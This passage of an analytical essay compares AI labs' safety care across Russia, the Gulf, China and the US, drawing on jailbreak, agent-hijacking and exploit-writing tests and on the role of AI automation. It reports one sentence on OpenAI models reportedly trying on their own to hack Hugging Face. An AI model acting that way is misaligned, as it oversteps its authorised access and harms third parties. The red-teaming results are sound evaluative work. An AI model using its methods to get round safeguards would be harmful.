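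People left for many reasons, including sanctions, fear of the call-up and opposition to the war, so their departure was only partly a moral refusal. The state has also frightened people away from its own laboratories. Starting in 2022, the security services arrested three hypersonics specialists from one Novosibirsk institute for treason, although hypersonics was the field where the government most wanted to lead. In a 2023 open letter, their colleagues said that the best students were refusing to join them and that their best young staff were leaving science.

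None of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index is Russian, and the institute that publishes the index chooses companies mainly for the capability of their models. But Russia also lost legal access to advanced chips in 2022, and Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, were the hardest equipment to replace. Because Russia lost people and chips together, it is hard to tell how much each loss weakened its AI development.

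Some Russian companies have partly made up for the talent lost to emigration by using foreign models. T-Bank, a private bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, which gave it capability its own staff did not have to create. Sber, Yandex and other companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021, but independent safety tests of Russian models are rare, so nobody can say confidently whether the emigration made these companies less careful.

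### Hiring abroad in the Gulf

The Gulf states have money and can buy advanced chips, but they have few experienced AI researchers of their own. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most powerful processors. Their laboratories recruit abroad by offering high, untaxed salaries, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University.

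The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon models briefly led the rankings of open-weight models in 2023. Soon afterwards, several people who had worked on Falcon founded their own company, Adaptive ML, with an office in Paris. In 2025 the university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. No Gulf laboratory has yet reached the frontier, despite good salaries and plentiful chips. New hires may need many years to become a team that can pass on its experience, especially if key members leave after one project.

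There is little evidence about how careful these laboratories are. The security firm Adversa said it had jailbroken the Emirati model K2 Think (tricked it into ignoring its safety rules) within hours of its release. The model's visible reasoning had revealed the rules, which helped the firm get around them. This looks like an avoidable mistake, but many other developers have made similar ones.

### Do Chinese models have weaker safeguards?

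In September 2025 CAISI, which is part of NIST, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models answered 8% (NIST, 2025).

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and that jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working exploits. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

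These tests compare the models under different conditions. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models as customers get them, including any separate programs that block dangerous requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a similar choice for its new safety index. This is the right way to find out what an attacker could get from each model, but the results partly reflect the decision to release the weights, so they are weaker evidence about whether Z.ai's engineers are worse than Anthropic's at teaching a model to refuse.

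The decision to release a model's weights also reflects how careful a laboratory is. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI's results show only how easily people can misuse the model through ordinary prompts.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports to China, so it has some interest in finding Chinese models unsafe. A former American official argued in Just Security that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a proper safety standard. But CAISI has also reported results that favour China. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and none worked.

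Private Western laboratories can also have weak safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI tested four closed models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. More recent tests in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google has some of the best AI researchers in the world, so a shortage of talent can hardly explain its results.

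Good staff don't prevent every accident. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, according to The Decoder.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence from before 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

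| Company | Home | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Published a safety framework? | Answered the survey? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | No | No |
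| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The overall scores depend heavily on what companies publish, so they favour companies that have the staff to write long policy documents and are used to doing so. The grade for current harms relies more on how models and companies have behaved, including benchmark results and serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on this grade than Meta, xAI and Mistral.

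The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. The institute also admits that it cannot always tell a bad safety programme from a secretive one.

A published framework may not change much anyway. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous level. Some now say that whether they pause would depend on what competitors do. Leaders in the race model behave similarly when their lead is narrow.

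The index also leaves out government institutes. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. DeepSeek, a private company, had not published one by the following summer. State-owned laboratories therefore do not always pay less attention to safety than private ones. But the Shanghai laboratory has less to lose from being cautious because it doesn't have to sell a chatbot.

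### Moonshot trims a model's hacking skills

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits and deliberately reduced this ability (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Maier considers this an unusual thing to describe in a launch announcement. According to company figures in The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material from the training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

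This is evidence of care from a Chinese company. It gave up some capability, and the method suits an open-weight model because users can remove refusals more easily than they can add skills the model never learned. But the released model still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would otherwise have gained, and someone with the right data could train it in the missing skills. K3.1 Pro is probably more dangerous than K3 in terms of deliberate harm, though less dangerous than it could have been.

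### Skill, incentives or law?

Incentives seem to explain GLM-5.2's uneven results better than skill does. Business customers want an agent that criminals can't hijack, and Z.ai made one that resisted every public attack CAISI tried. Few customers pay extra for a model that refuses biology questions, and the same engineers seem to have protected the public less well.

Skill may still matter for the hardest problems. Under more persistent automated attacks, American closed models took longer to break than GLM-5.2, and the blocking programs that protect them are difficult to build well. A company short of chips may also be reluctant to use computing power to check every request.

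The law influences what companies are careful about. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess public chatbots and register them with the authorities, a process that focuses heavily on politically forbidden content. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The Safety Index reviewers said the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected national regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

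American companies have also acted under government pressure. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government asked it to, and that officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Some of the care that outsiders attribute to these companies' staff may be a response to this pressure.

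Law has not been enough to make laboratories careful everywhere. Mistral came last in the index, although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world.

### How much work do the staff still do?

These comparisons all assume that a laboratory's abilities depend on its people, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's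 own models.

Writing 45 times as much code does not mean making progress 45 times as fast. If an engineer spent 30% of the day writing code and AI now does this instantly, the engineer can finish only about 43% more work in the same time, because the other 70% takes as long as before. AI also helps with much of that 70%, but people still have to decide what to build and check whether it works.

A simple model shows how automation could change the effect of losing staff. Suppose a laboratory's research output is

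L^a × K^(1 − a)

where L is skilled labour, K is computing power (including the AI agents that run on it) and a is the importance of labour. The values here are only illustrations.

| | Labour matters as much as computing power (a = 0.5) | Agents do more of the work (a = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output lost if a fifth of the staff leave | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Output lost if a fifth of the computing power goes | 10.6% | 15.4% |
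| Rise in failure rate that cancels the benefit of losing the staff | 30% | 14% |

The last row treats lost output as lost capability and uses the earlier formula for total harm, with accidents making up 40% of that harm. As agents take over more of the work, a boycott weakens the project less, so a smaller increase in carelessness is enough to make the boycott harmful. Restricting chips also becomes more effective than discouraging engineers.

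### Can AI replace care as well as skill?

AI may restore lost capability faster than lost care because capability is easier to measure. A program either passes its tests or fails, so a developer can train an agent on millions of examples. Moonshot described how K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human and improved the controls through 167 tasks, until a figure that had collapsed within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds. It is harder to score whether an agent noticed a danger nobody had listed, as Edward Teller did when he wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air.

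Open-weight models make the difference larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A project whose security specialists had all resigned could download a model like this and recover some of their expertise. It could also remove the model's refusals, but it could not stop a human specialist from refusing. An AI agent that thinks a project is reckless also will not usually quit and tell the press why.

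The replacements may also be too similar to one another. Fifty copies of one model are likely to overlook the same fault, whereas engineers on a team of the same size differ in their training and worries.

Yet AI can do some careful work very well. CAISI already uses an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model it tests. At Minot, where four groups missed the nuclear warheads, an AI that compared every serial number with the plan might have caught the error at once. An AI would have helped less at the Mayak plutonium plant, because managers can ignore a warning from an AI at least as easily as one from an engineer.

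Computing power limits replacement too. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, which is far too much for a home computer, and running thousands of agents would take a large data centre. Governments can afford one more easily than a group like Aum Shinrikyo could. A secret laboratory would still miss out on some improvements because it would have few users to learn from. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that closed laboratories might pull ahead by training their models on user feedback.

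A closed model's refusals offer some protection. A weapons project that relied on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have to defeat safeguards that held in FAR.AI's tests, and Anthropic or OpenAI could close its account. But refusals don't constrain the laboratory that develops the model, because it can train the next version to comply.

How much AI agents make up for the loss of careful staff will therefore depend largely on why those staff left. A laboratory that valued its safety staff but lost them to a better-paying competitor has strong reason to have agents do as much of their work as possible. But if the staff left because managers ignored them, those managers are unlikely to use scarce computing power on agents that would raise the same objections.
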